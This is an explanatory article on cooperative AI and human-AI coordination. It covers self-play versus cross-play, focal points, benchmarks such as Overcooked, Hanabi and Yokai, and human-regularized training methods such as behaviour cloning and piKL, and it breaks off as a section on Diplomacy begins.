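# Cooperative AI and human-AI collaboration: how learned agents coordinate with people

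## Why an agent that succeeds with copies of itself can fail with a person

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial agents can work well with people and with each other. The field got its name largely from an agenda that Allan Dafoe and colleagues published in 2020. Citing that agenda, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes building agents that cooperate reliably with new partners, particularly people, as a central challenge.

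Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated task, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the agent has seen so far. A learner in a two-player task needs a partner, and the easiest one to provide is a copy of itself. Researchers call training with a copy self-play, and they use the same word for the score the agent gets with the copy. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, go and poker.

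Self-play works much less well when the players share a reward. Chirra and colleagues reprint results from Overcooked V2, a computer game in which two cooks prepare and deliver food in a shared kitchen. On six kitchen layouts, self-play agents averaged between 145 and 195 points with copies of themselves. When experimenters paired agents from separate runs of the same training program, the averages fell to between −81 and 40. The kitchens, rules and learning method were the same in both cases, and only the partner changed.

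### One score, several points of view

The standard model of such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which each agent acts on a partial view and its actions change the situation for everybody. Hanabi, a cooperative card game used heavily in the field, is a good example. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see every hand except their own. They can play a card, discard one or use one of a limited number of hints to tell a partner something about that partner's hand, and all the players share a single score.

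In symbols, the game is a tuple

$$(\mathcal S,\; n,\; \{A^i\},\; \{O^i\},\; P,\; R,\; T,\; \gamma,\; \rho_0).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of possible states (in Hanabi, every arrangement of deck, hands and table) and $n$ is the number of players. Player $i$ chooses from the actions $A^i$ and sees the part of the state that the observation function $O^i$ reveals. When the players take the joint action $\mathbf a$ in state $s$, the transition function $P$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R(s,\mathbf a)$ gives the reward. $T$ is the number of steps, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less, and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. $R$ has no index $i$ because all players share one reward.

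By step $t$, player $i$ has a history $\tau^i_t$ of its own observations and actions. Its policy $\pi^i(a \mid \tau^i_t)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. A joint policy $\pi = (\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n)$ fills every seat, and its expected return is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf a_t)\Big].$$

Suppose now that two laboratories, A and B, each train a pair of players for a two-player game. A's self-play score is $J(\pi_A^1,\pi_A^2)$. The cross-play score breaks up the pairs. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define it as the average over both ways of mixing them:

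$$\tfrac12\big[J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)+J(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\big].$$

The usual experiment runs one training algorithm several times from different random seeds, pairs the resulting agents in every combination, and records the scores in a square table. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) places self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in all other cells. The difference between the average self-play score and the average cross-play score measures how much an agent's success depends on the partner it trained with. Chirra and colleagues say that a high cross-play score between seeds is necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers, because agents from one algorithm may share habits that no person has.

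A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given partner or mix of partners. For player 1 facing $\pi^2$, it is the $\pi^1$ that maximises $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. In successful self-play, each policy in the pair ends up as a best response to the other. Many different pairs can have that property in the same game, and each embodies a convention. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if both partners use it, as driving on the left is a good rule only where everyone else does it. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, take the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who described conventions in 1969 as regularities that sustain themselves once people follow them.

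Agents invent conventions that a person would not guess. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions Hanabi agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. The hint is an efficient and precise signal between two such agents, but a person would think it was only about colour.

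### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of the problem. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They each get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels that both players could refer to, so neither player has a reason to prefer one. If both choose at random, they match with probability $10 \times (1/10)^2 = 0.1$, which is also each player's expected score.

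If one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1, a player who looks only at the rewards will discard the 0.9 lever. Two such players choosing at random among the other nine score $9 \times (1/9)^2 \approx 0.11$ on average. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they score 0.9 every time. Two strangers can coordinate on it because it is the only lever each can single out from the description of the game.

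Self-play never leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever, because a pair training together can get the full 1.0 by settling on any of the nine better levers. Which of the nine they settle on depends on chance events in the run, so two separately trained agents match about one time in nine, although each always succeeds with its own copy. Hu and colleagues based a training method, other-play, on the reasoning that leads to the 0.9 lever.

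That reasoning depends on an assumption about the partner. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner takes the odd lever, with the rest of the probability spread evenly over the other nine. The odd lever is then worth $0.9p$ and any other lever $(1-p)/9$, so the odd one is better when $p$ exceeds about 0.11. Even a slight suspicion that the partner has thought about the problem is enough to justify choosing it. With a partner trained through self-play, for whom $p$ is zero, the odd lever earns nothing.

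People do not always choose the odd option out. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) reviews experiments by Bardsley and colleagues in which a typical game had four options paying 10 and one paying 9. Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often. The other games in the Amsterdam sessions had obvious odd ones out, which may have prompted people to look for one in these games too. An agent that reliably takes the odd option would have done well with the Amsterdam subjects and poorly with the Nottingham ones.

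Real tasks often offer a safe option of the same kind. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that meet head-on and can avoid a collision by both swerving left, both swerving right, or slowing down. Self-play teaches each pair to swerve to one side, picked at random, so robots from different training runs crash half the time when paired.

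### Why a partner's mistake helps in one game and hurts in another

The players in the lever game make no mistakes, but people do. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to show why mistakes matter much more when the reward is shared. In both trees, the agent moves left or right, and then the person moves left or right.

In the competitive tree, the person wants the agent's score to be low. The agent plans for the most damaging reply and moves right, expecting a score of 3. The person then mistakenly goes right, and the agent gets 7. In the shared tree, both want the score to be high. The agent plans on the most helpful reply and moves left, expecting a score of 8. The person then mistakenly goes left, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

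The same holds for any pair of trees like these. Let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's score when it does $a$ and the person replies $b$. The competitive agent picks the $a$ that maximises $\min_b u(a,b)$, so no reply can push the score below the predicted value. The cooperative agent picks the $a$ that maximises $\max_b u(a,b)$, so the predicted value is the highest score it can get. A worse reply lowers the score, and nothing in the calculation limits how far.

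Carroll and colleagues suggest that self-play agents could beat human experts without ever having met a human partly because, in a competitive game, a person's mistakes tend to help the agent, even when they lead to situations it did not see in training. This is guaranteed only for a policy that has solved the game, and a trained network comes close at best. Competitive games with two players also avoid the problem of conventions. Treutlein and colleagues note that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable, so it does not matter which one training finds.

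In a kitchen game that Carroll and colleagues designed to make coordination matter, self-play agents did far worse with a program that imitated people than with copies of themselves. They also did worse with real people, though the drop was somewhat less dramatic. Mixed teams of people and self-play agents had earlier done well at the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, which seems to count against this finding. Carroll and colleagues reply that the agents' individual skill may account for those results, since a very strong player can help a team win without coordinating much.

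An agent can fail with a new partner because the partner plays badly, or because the partner plays well but follows a different convention. Cross-play between competent agents mostly detects the second problem, while play with a person can involve both problems.

### Focal points

People who cannot talk to each other still coordinate surprisingly often. According to the American Economic Association, the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City without being able to contact each other. Many chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out although nothing in the payoffs favours it.

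*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two people each pick a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random choices would match 1% of the time. People do better because they tend to choose 1, 50 or 100.

These answers depend on knowledge people had before the game. Hu and colleagues observe that focal points usually come from labels that have meaning for both players because of a shared past. Everybody in the New York exercise knew about the station and knew that others knew. An agent trained from scratch starts with only a reward signal and random parameters. If its programmers number the levers from 1 to 10, the number 1 is an input like any other, and two agents from different training runs share no history that could make it special.

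Some shared conventions are taught explicitly. Fukushima and Puphal studied 425 two-player Hanabi games from a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of hints. For each card played, they calculated how likely the play was to fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. People's plays failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted, compared with 22 points for the most convention-dependent artificial agents in the study. The difference came mainly from hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. When such a hint was a colour, people's plays failed 61 points less often than predicted, and the agents' plays 14 points less often. The agents had a higher average score, 24.2 against 18.5, but were weaker at the code this community had learned. Many casual players don't know that code either, so an agent that mastered it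 could still confuse a beginner.

Unlike agents trained only with copies of themselves, large language models learn from human writing and so absorb some human associations. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models coordination questions that earlier experimenters had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models in their main comparison kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but fell clearly behind on the Nottingham ones, where the answer that stood out often depended on culture.

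Two models may also differ in which convention they call natural. Hayler and colleagues tested models on a game called Cat and Dog, in which Alice sees an animal and Bob must guess which it is. A right guess earns each of them 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light at no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Removing the wall guarantees a net 5 points. If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses the opposite animal, the signal earns $20p - 10$ on average, which is more than 5 only if $p$ is above three quarters. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "light on" for cat as the usual mapping. GPT-5.2 as Bob called "light on" for dog the natural convention. Both models belong to an older generation, but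 training on human text did not give them a common focal point in this episode.

### Four related problems

Researchers study several versions of the stranger problem, and a good solution to one can be a bad solution to another.

*Zero-shot coordination* means coordinating at first meeting with a partner the agent never trained with. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule independent designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, should agree on if they cannot agree on the strategies it will produce. Each designer trains an agent separately, and the agents then meet once. Each agent's partner is unfamiliar, but its designer also prepared it to work with unfamiliar partners.

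*Ad hoc teamwork* drops that last assumption. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) compares the situation to that of bystanders who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or first-aid training, and to that of a footballer who joins a pick-up game abroad. The newcomer has to work out what its teammates can do and adapt during the task. The teammates may be old programs that nobody can change any more. To compare two candidates, the paper proposes drawing a competent team from a pool, removing one member at random, and putting each candidate in that member's place in turn. The candidate with the higher total score over many teams and tasks is the better teammate.

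The lever game shows the difference between ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc agent trained to work with a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the levers with a reward of 1.0, because its partners choose those levers. An agent built for zero-shot coordination chooses the lever with a reward of 0.9. Usage has since become looser. *CooT* (2025) applies "ad hoc teamwork" to unfamiliar partners in general and keeps "zero-shot" for agents that do not adapt to the partner during play.

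*Helping with an unknown goal* drops the Dec-POMDP's assumption that the agent knows $R$. The two parties still want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is, and the agent has to infer it from what the person does. Theorists call this an assistance game. For example, a robot that coordinates perfectly on making onion soup is little use to someone who wanted tomato soup. The Overcooked agents of Carroll and colleagues did not have to infer the goal, since every delivered soup earned a known reward.

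*Cooperating when interests differ* replaces the single reward $R$ with a separate $R^i$ for each player. In this mixed-motive setting, the players still benefit from agreeing but prefer different agreements. Even a small conflict of interest can make a focal point less effective. Faillo and colleagues describe an experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich in which pairs of University of Chicago students tried to choose the same building from two options, the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building. With equal payoffs, they coordinated very well. When each building paid a different player slightly more, they matched no more often than chance would predict. Isoni and colleagues later framed similar games as bargaining and found that people coordinated better than chance, but still worse than when their interests coincided.

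## Choosing a test of coordination

Two agents can score badly together without a real coordination problem. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the Button Game, a variant of Cat and Dog. Alice again sees the animal, but she signals by pressing any of several buttons. Whichever she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal.

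Bob can always win by checking whether the number is odd or even, so the players don't need to agree on anything. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs by self-play, the agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with partners from other pairs. Each Bob had learned only the bulbs his own Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

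Gessler and colleagues list three possible causes of a gap between self-play and cross-play: training that ended in a poor policy, a good policy that breaks down in unfamiliar situations, and incompatible conventions. They call only the third a true coordination challenge. A test of it needs at least two good solutions that fail when partners use different ones. The Button Game doesn't meet this requirement because it has only one sensible rule for Bob.

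The partners also have to depend on each other. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, separate tasks that need every team member from tasks that one member could finish alone. In the second kind, a person may do the work of an idle agent, and the team's score will still look good. Their remedy is to count handoffs. Player $i$ depends on player $j$ when

$$\mathrm{add}(a_j^{t}) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i^{t+k}),$$

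which means that the facts $j$'s action makes true at step $t$ are among those that $i$'s action needs $k$ steps later. For example, one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. The handoff counts as constructive only if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks don't simply pass it back and forth.

A test of communication needs hidden information. If all players see everything, each can work out a good joint plan from the current state, and they fail only if they choose clashing plans at the same time, as with the swerving robots. They never have to tell each other anything, so the test can't show whether they would understand each other's signals. The test also needs some randomness, because if the game always starts and unfolds in the same way, the players can follow a memorised list of moves.

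### Overcooked-AI

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with the tile in front. Both cooks see the whole kitchen. The games they scored lasted 400 steps.

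They designed five kitchens:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily collide. They mostly need to stay out of each other's way.
- In *Asymmetric Advantages*, one cook has a short route from the onions to a pot and the other has a short route from a pot to the serving area. They do best if each takes the job that suits their side.
- *Coordination Ring* has a single loop of free squares, which the cooks have to travel without blocking each other.
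- In *Forced Coordination*, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. The weaker player limits the score.
- In *Counter Circuit*, the cooks can carry onions around a long counter, but it is faster to pass them across it.

Other researchers have since written their own versions. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) warns that these versions differ vastly in difficulty, so a score means little unless readers know which version was used.

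### How much coordination the original kitchens need

Overcooked-AI became one of the most popular tests of coordination with people. Gessler and colleagues suspected that agents were failing in it for the same reason as in the Button Game. To test this, they trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more that also played only with copies of themselves but started their practice games from varied positions. They collected these positions by pairing the agents with each other and saving every tenth state of their games, and they refreshed the collection repeatedly during training.

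| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play / cross-play | Varied starts: self-play / cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Two of the kitchens already had almost no gap. In Forced Coordination, varied starts cut the gap from 61 points to 8. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come largely from unfamiliar states and that the original game is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination.

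That conclusion is a little too strong for the other two kitchens. Cross-play scores more than doubled there, but gaps of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit remained. Gessler and colleagues themselves think Coordination Ring probably has two equally good strategies. Conventions can also matter more in other cooking games. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) reports that coordination is sensitive to conventions in a version with chopping, plating and several vegetables, because many joint plans earn similar scores.

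The experiment is also more useful for diagnosing coordination failures than for fixing them. The saved states came from games between the same agents that were later tested together, and a designer preparing an agent for an unfamiliar partner has no such recordings.

Coping with unfamiliar states is a large part of working with people. Gessler and colleagues tried the agents in Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration. Even in Cramped Room, when a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept putting down and picking up the same onion. A person can still find an agent useless in a kitchen where separately trained agents work together almost perfectly.

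### OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that agents would have to exchange information. Each cook sees only the area within a set distance. The game has several ingredients and picks the recipe at random, and a cook can read the recipe only near a recipe indicator. Designers can also randomise the starting positions and take points away for a wrong dish. The six main layouts come in three pairs, each with a simple and a more complex kitchen.

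In the *Grounded Coordination* kitchens, one cook sees the recipe and the other has to prepare it. The first cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, but loses points by doing so. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing a code, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, but a stranger doesn't know the code. The kitchens extend the Cat and Dog game over many steps and test whether an agent will give up points to send a signal that anyone can understand.

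The kitchens in *Test-Time Protocol Formation* have no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to work out a code as they play. A fixed policy is not enough, because what a signal means depends on the partner.

The *Demo Cook* kitchens have neither the button nor the feedback. The cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and the partner has to recognize this as a demonstration.

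The researchers tried varied starting states again to check the design. Cross-play improved in five of the six kitchens but stayed below zero in all four Grounded Coordination and Test-Time kitchens. The exception was the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where the cross-play score rose from 36 to 112, compared with 170 in self-play. Unfamiliar states therefore still accounted for much of the original gap in that kitchen.

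Chirra and colleagues point out that each of the six kitchens tests a single ability. They added two more open-ended ones, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. Their coding agents, which are language models with tools to write, run and revise programs, now do well in all eight.

### Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test of reasoning about what others believe and intend. Players see every hand but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour from 1 to 5 and scores a point at the end for every card in a stack, so the maximum score is 25.

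To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. The hint must be true, and it uses the player's turn and one of eight shared tokens. The team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero. Many earlier studies let such teams keep their points, which makes the reported scores higher than they would be under the official rule.

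Players have too few hint tokens to tell each other everything about their cards. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints: 8 from the starting tokens, 4 from completed stacks and 17 from discards. Giving both the colour and the number of 25 cards, one card at a time, would take 50 hints. Players therefore have to consider why a partner chose a particular hint.

Experienced players rely heavily on such inferences in a move called the finesse. Suppose that the red stack is empty, Bob holds the red 1 without knowing it, and Carol, who plays after him, holds the red 2. Alice tells Carol that the card is a 2, and Carol will probably think she should play it. Bob can see that this would be a mistake. The best explanation for Alice's hint is that he holds the red 1 himself, probably as his newest card. He plays it, and Carol can then play her 2, so the team has played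 two cards using one token. If Bob instead decides that Alice made a mistake, Carol may play her 2 too early and lose the team a life.

A normal human score is hard to determine. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released 1,858 two-player games from an online community, with an average score of 23.4. The 425 human games that Fukushima and Puphal analysed averaged only 18.5. Part of the difference may be that the released set includes no team that lost all its lives, since the lowest score in that set is 13. Dizdarević and colleagues also trained bots to stand in for human partners, using a much larger set of games.

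Hanabi has lost some of its value for comparing training methods. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best method now averages 24.48 in self-play and 24.47 when separately trained agents play together. Such agents still do much worse with bots trained on human games, so Hanabi remains a demanding test when those bots are the partners.

### Yokai

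Ruhdorfer and colleagues chose another card game, Yokai, partly because Hanabi was nearly solved in this narrow sense. Players must group face-down cards by colour. The original game has 16 cards in four colours, but the researchers mostly use nine cards in three colours.

On each turn a player secretly looks at two cards and moves one, keeping all the cards connected. The player then either turns over a new hint card or places one that is already face up. A hint card can show more than one colour, and a player may put it on a card of a colour it doesn't show, so a hint can be vague or false. Players can also learn from each other's moves. If Ana knows that a card is blue and sees Ben move it next to a card he has just looked at, she can guess that the second card is blue too.

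Instead of looking at cards, a player can end the game. If the colours are grouped correctly, the score is

$$S = 5N_{\text{face down}} + 2N_{\text{not placed}} + N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the terms count hint cards still face down, turned over but not placed, placed correctly and placed wrongly. The two-player, nine-card game has four hint cards. A team that uses all of them correctly gets 4 points, while one that stops with two still face down and two correctly placed gets 12. If the grouping is wrong, the team earns nothing and can lose a few points. A good player therefore has to judge when the two of them know enough between them.

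Ruhdorfer and colleagues give a human reference score of 5.7, with a standard error of 0.5. It comes from 25 games by five people aged 24 to 28, and the researchers call it a rough illustration. Each pair played a practice round and then five scored games, so they had time to get used to each other. The players had to remember the cards they had seen, whereas the agents in the main experiments could still see the colours of cards they had already looked at. Chirra and colleagues' best coding agents have since scored above 5.7 without being shown those colours, but this is weak evidence about how the agents compare with people in general.

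A test of coordination must also be easy enough for agents to do well with copies of themselves. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' agents couldn't do this in the 16-card version of Yokai, where they scored zero. When agents fail with both copies and other partners, a small gap between the two scores isn't evidence of coordination, so the researchers recommended the nine-card version. Coding agents can now play the 16-card game, so it can be used to test them.

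### The objection to small games

A handful of small games have dominated this research. Gessler and colleagues warn that a whole community can overfit to one environment, because researchers keep the methods that suit it. Results from Yokai provide some direct evidence of this. Of three leading training methods, other-play does worst in Hanabi but best in two-player, nine-card Yokai. The comparison covers only three methods and two games, but it suggests that a ranking based on Hanabi alone is unreliable.

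Hayler and colleagues argue that small games are useful because each can isolate one ability, such as choosing a safe option when there is no shared convention. In a large game, an agent may lose for many reasons at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. The researchers also found that failures in the tiny Cat and Dog game persisted in Hanabi. This is a good reason to take failure in a small game seriously, but it doesn't show that success carries over. Testing that requires several different games.

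Newer tests differ in how much they let players communicate. *The Mind*, a card game used in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), has no turns or messages. Two players hold numbers from 1 to 100 and have to play them all in ascending order, so each can learn about the other's cards only from what the other has played and how long they wait. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets language models talk to each other as they work through 30 kitchen tasks, and measures the process as well as the result. *DuoCook* (2026) has a similar setting but doesn't test partnership, because one model controls both cooks and never has to work out what an independent partner will do.

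| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI | Whether an agent copes with a partner's unfamiliar movements and, in Forced Coordination, whether it can share the work | Whether it can communicate hidden information; in most kitchens, whether a good score came from cooperation |
| OvercookedV2 | Whether an agent can pay for a clear signal, form a code during play or learn from a demonstration | In the six original kitchens, whether it can combine these abilities |
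| Hanabi | Whether an agent can infer the intention behind a few true hints | Which of the best training methods is better, if the partners are only other runs of the same method |
| Yokai | Whether players can keep track of what both know and stop at the right time | How agents compare with people in general, since the reference comes from five players |

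## Training an agent on records of human play

Self-play agents have trouble with people partly because they never encounter human habits in training. The most direct remedy is to train an agent with a partner modeled on recordings of people playing. Researchers fit a model to the recordings to predict what a person would do next, then use reinforcement learning to train the agent to score as highly as possible with that model as its partner.

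The model usually comes from behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded decision is one example: the history $\tau$ that the player had seen, and the action $a$ that the player then took. A neural network $\pi_\theta$ gives a probability to every action, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(\tau,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid\tau),$$

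where $D$ is the set of recorded decisions. The loss is low when the network gave a high probability to what people actually did. The game's score doesn't appear in it, so the network learns people's mistakes along with their good moves.

If $\hat\pi_H$ is the finished model, the agent's training objective is the best response to it:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi,\hat\pi_H).$$

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, explain why this is a simpler problem than learning with a partner who is also learning. The partner's policy is fixed, so the agent can treat it as part of the environment, like the cooking time of a soup. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ of a game with no hidden information, the next state is $s'$ with probability

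$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \hat\pi_H(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

where $b$ runs over the partner's possible actions. This turns a two-player game into a one-player game, for which standard methods work well. If the model matched people exactly, the best response would be the ideal partner for them. In practice the model is always somewhat wrong.

### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this method in 2019 in their five Overcooked kitchens. For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between people, totalling about 18,000 time steps. They split the games in half and cloned a separate model from each half. They trained the agent with one model and kept the other, the human proxy, for testing, so that no agent would be tested with the model it had trained with.

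The researchers paired several agents with the proxy. One was trained by self-play. Another came from population-based training, in which a group of agents practise together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. A third was the training clone, and a fourth was a best response to that clone. The researchers also trained an agent with the proxy itself to estimate the highest achievable score.

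The self-play and population-based agents struggled even to match the clone. The best response did much better and came closer to the estimated ceiling. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited beside it while its partner filled the bottom one. The best response had learned to use both. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent usually acted as if everyone would move around the loop in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

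Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The best-response agent scored higher than both other types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant, and in some kitchens it also outscored pairs of people.

The best-response agent had a smaller advantage with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people learn during a game. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same path to the serving area, even if a person stood in the way. People learned to move aside, but the proxy couldn't learn during a game. Such adjustments mainly help agents with odd, rigid habits, and the best-response agent has fewer of these. It also couldn't learn to make use of a partner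 who adapts, because its training partner never did. They add that their clones were very poor models of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so agents trained with them learned to expect the wrong behavior.

Another possible explanation for the best response's success is that it saw a wider range of situations in training, because a clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner. If so, it may not have mattered that the variety came from people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population-based training should also make agents more robust and it didn't help. The explanation looks more plausible now, because Gessler and colleagues later recovered much of the lost cross-play score in the same kitchens by varying the starting positions, without any human data. However, their partners were other artificial agents, so their result doesn't show how much of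 the benefit with people came from variety alone.

### Why clones get stuck or play weakly

Some of the Overcooked clones got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues had to add a rule that made a stuck clone move at random. A clone learns only from situations that people reached, and two people who bump into each other presumably soon stop. A small error can therefore take the clone into an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another error.

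In Hanabi, these errors can lose the game. Dizdarević and colleagues trained agents to imitate the players in 46,525 three-player games, in which people averaged almost 23 points out of 25. When the agents played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives and scored zero in about 71% of games.

Even with a lot of data, a program trained to imitate people may not play at their level. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Maia chess programs, each of which learned from roughly 10 million games by players of similar strength. The programs trained on weak players seem to play better than those players, because individuals' odd mistakes average out. The program trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of rating points short of them, except in very fast games. Strong players plan ahead when they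 have time, and a network that picks moves without search has trouble matching them.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning as a best response to a clone can also learn strange moves that raise its score with the clone but would confuse a person. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, cloned Hanabi players from about 240,000 games. The clone averaged 19.72 points with a copy of itself, but a best response averaged 23.19 with the clone. The researchers suspect that the second score is so high partly because the best response had overfitted to the clone's flaws.

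### Planning that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues, most of them at Meta, proposed a method called piKL that combines a clone with planning. The planner looks for high-scoring moves but pays a penalty for departing from what the clone would do. Player $i$ maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\hat\pi_H),$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, and

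$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\hat\pi_H)=\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\hat\pi_H(a)}.$$

This last quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the player favours actions that people rarely take. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, the best policy for a single decision is

$$\pi(a)\propto \hat\pi_H(a)\,\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

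Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but B is worth one point more. With $\lambda = 10$, the formula gives B a probability of about 22%, close to the human rate. With $\lambda = 1$ the probability is 40%, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ it is 97%. If the two moves are worth the same, the exponential terms cancel and the policy copies the human proportions exactly. This is useful for coordination, because several conventions may be equally good and the agent needs the one that people use. Planning also catches blunders that do their damage within a few moves, even where the clone had little training data.

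When several players act at once, the value of a move depends on what the others choose. The algorithm therefore simulates the decision many times. In round $t$ each player uses

$$\pi_i^{t}(a)\propto\exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)+\lambda\log\hat\pi_H(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}+\lambda}\right\},$$

where $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average value of $a$ against the others' choices in earlier rounds. The number $\kappa$ shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on, which brings the rule closer to the single-decision formula.

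Jacob and colleagues found that a moderate penalty for departing from a clone of human play could make an agent both stronger and more human-like. In chess and Go they used a standard search method that has a similar penalty built in. Adding this search to the strongest Maia chess model raised the share of human moves it predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%, and some settings also won more than 90% of games against the clone alone. In the board game Diplomacy, piKL with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.001$ it predicted human moves better and scored higher than planning without a penalty.

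### Diplodocus and CICERO

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies even though only one of them can win. If nobody wins outright, a player with $C_i$ centres scores $C_i^2/\sum_j C_j^2$. A player who does as well as everyone else therefore averages one seventh, or about 14%.

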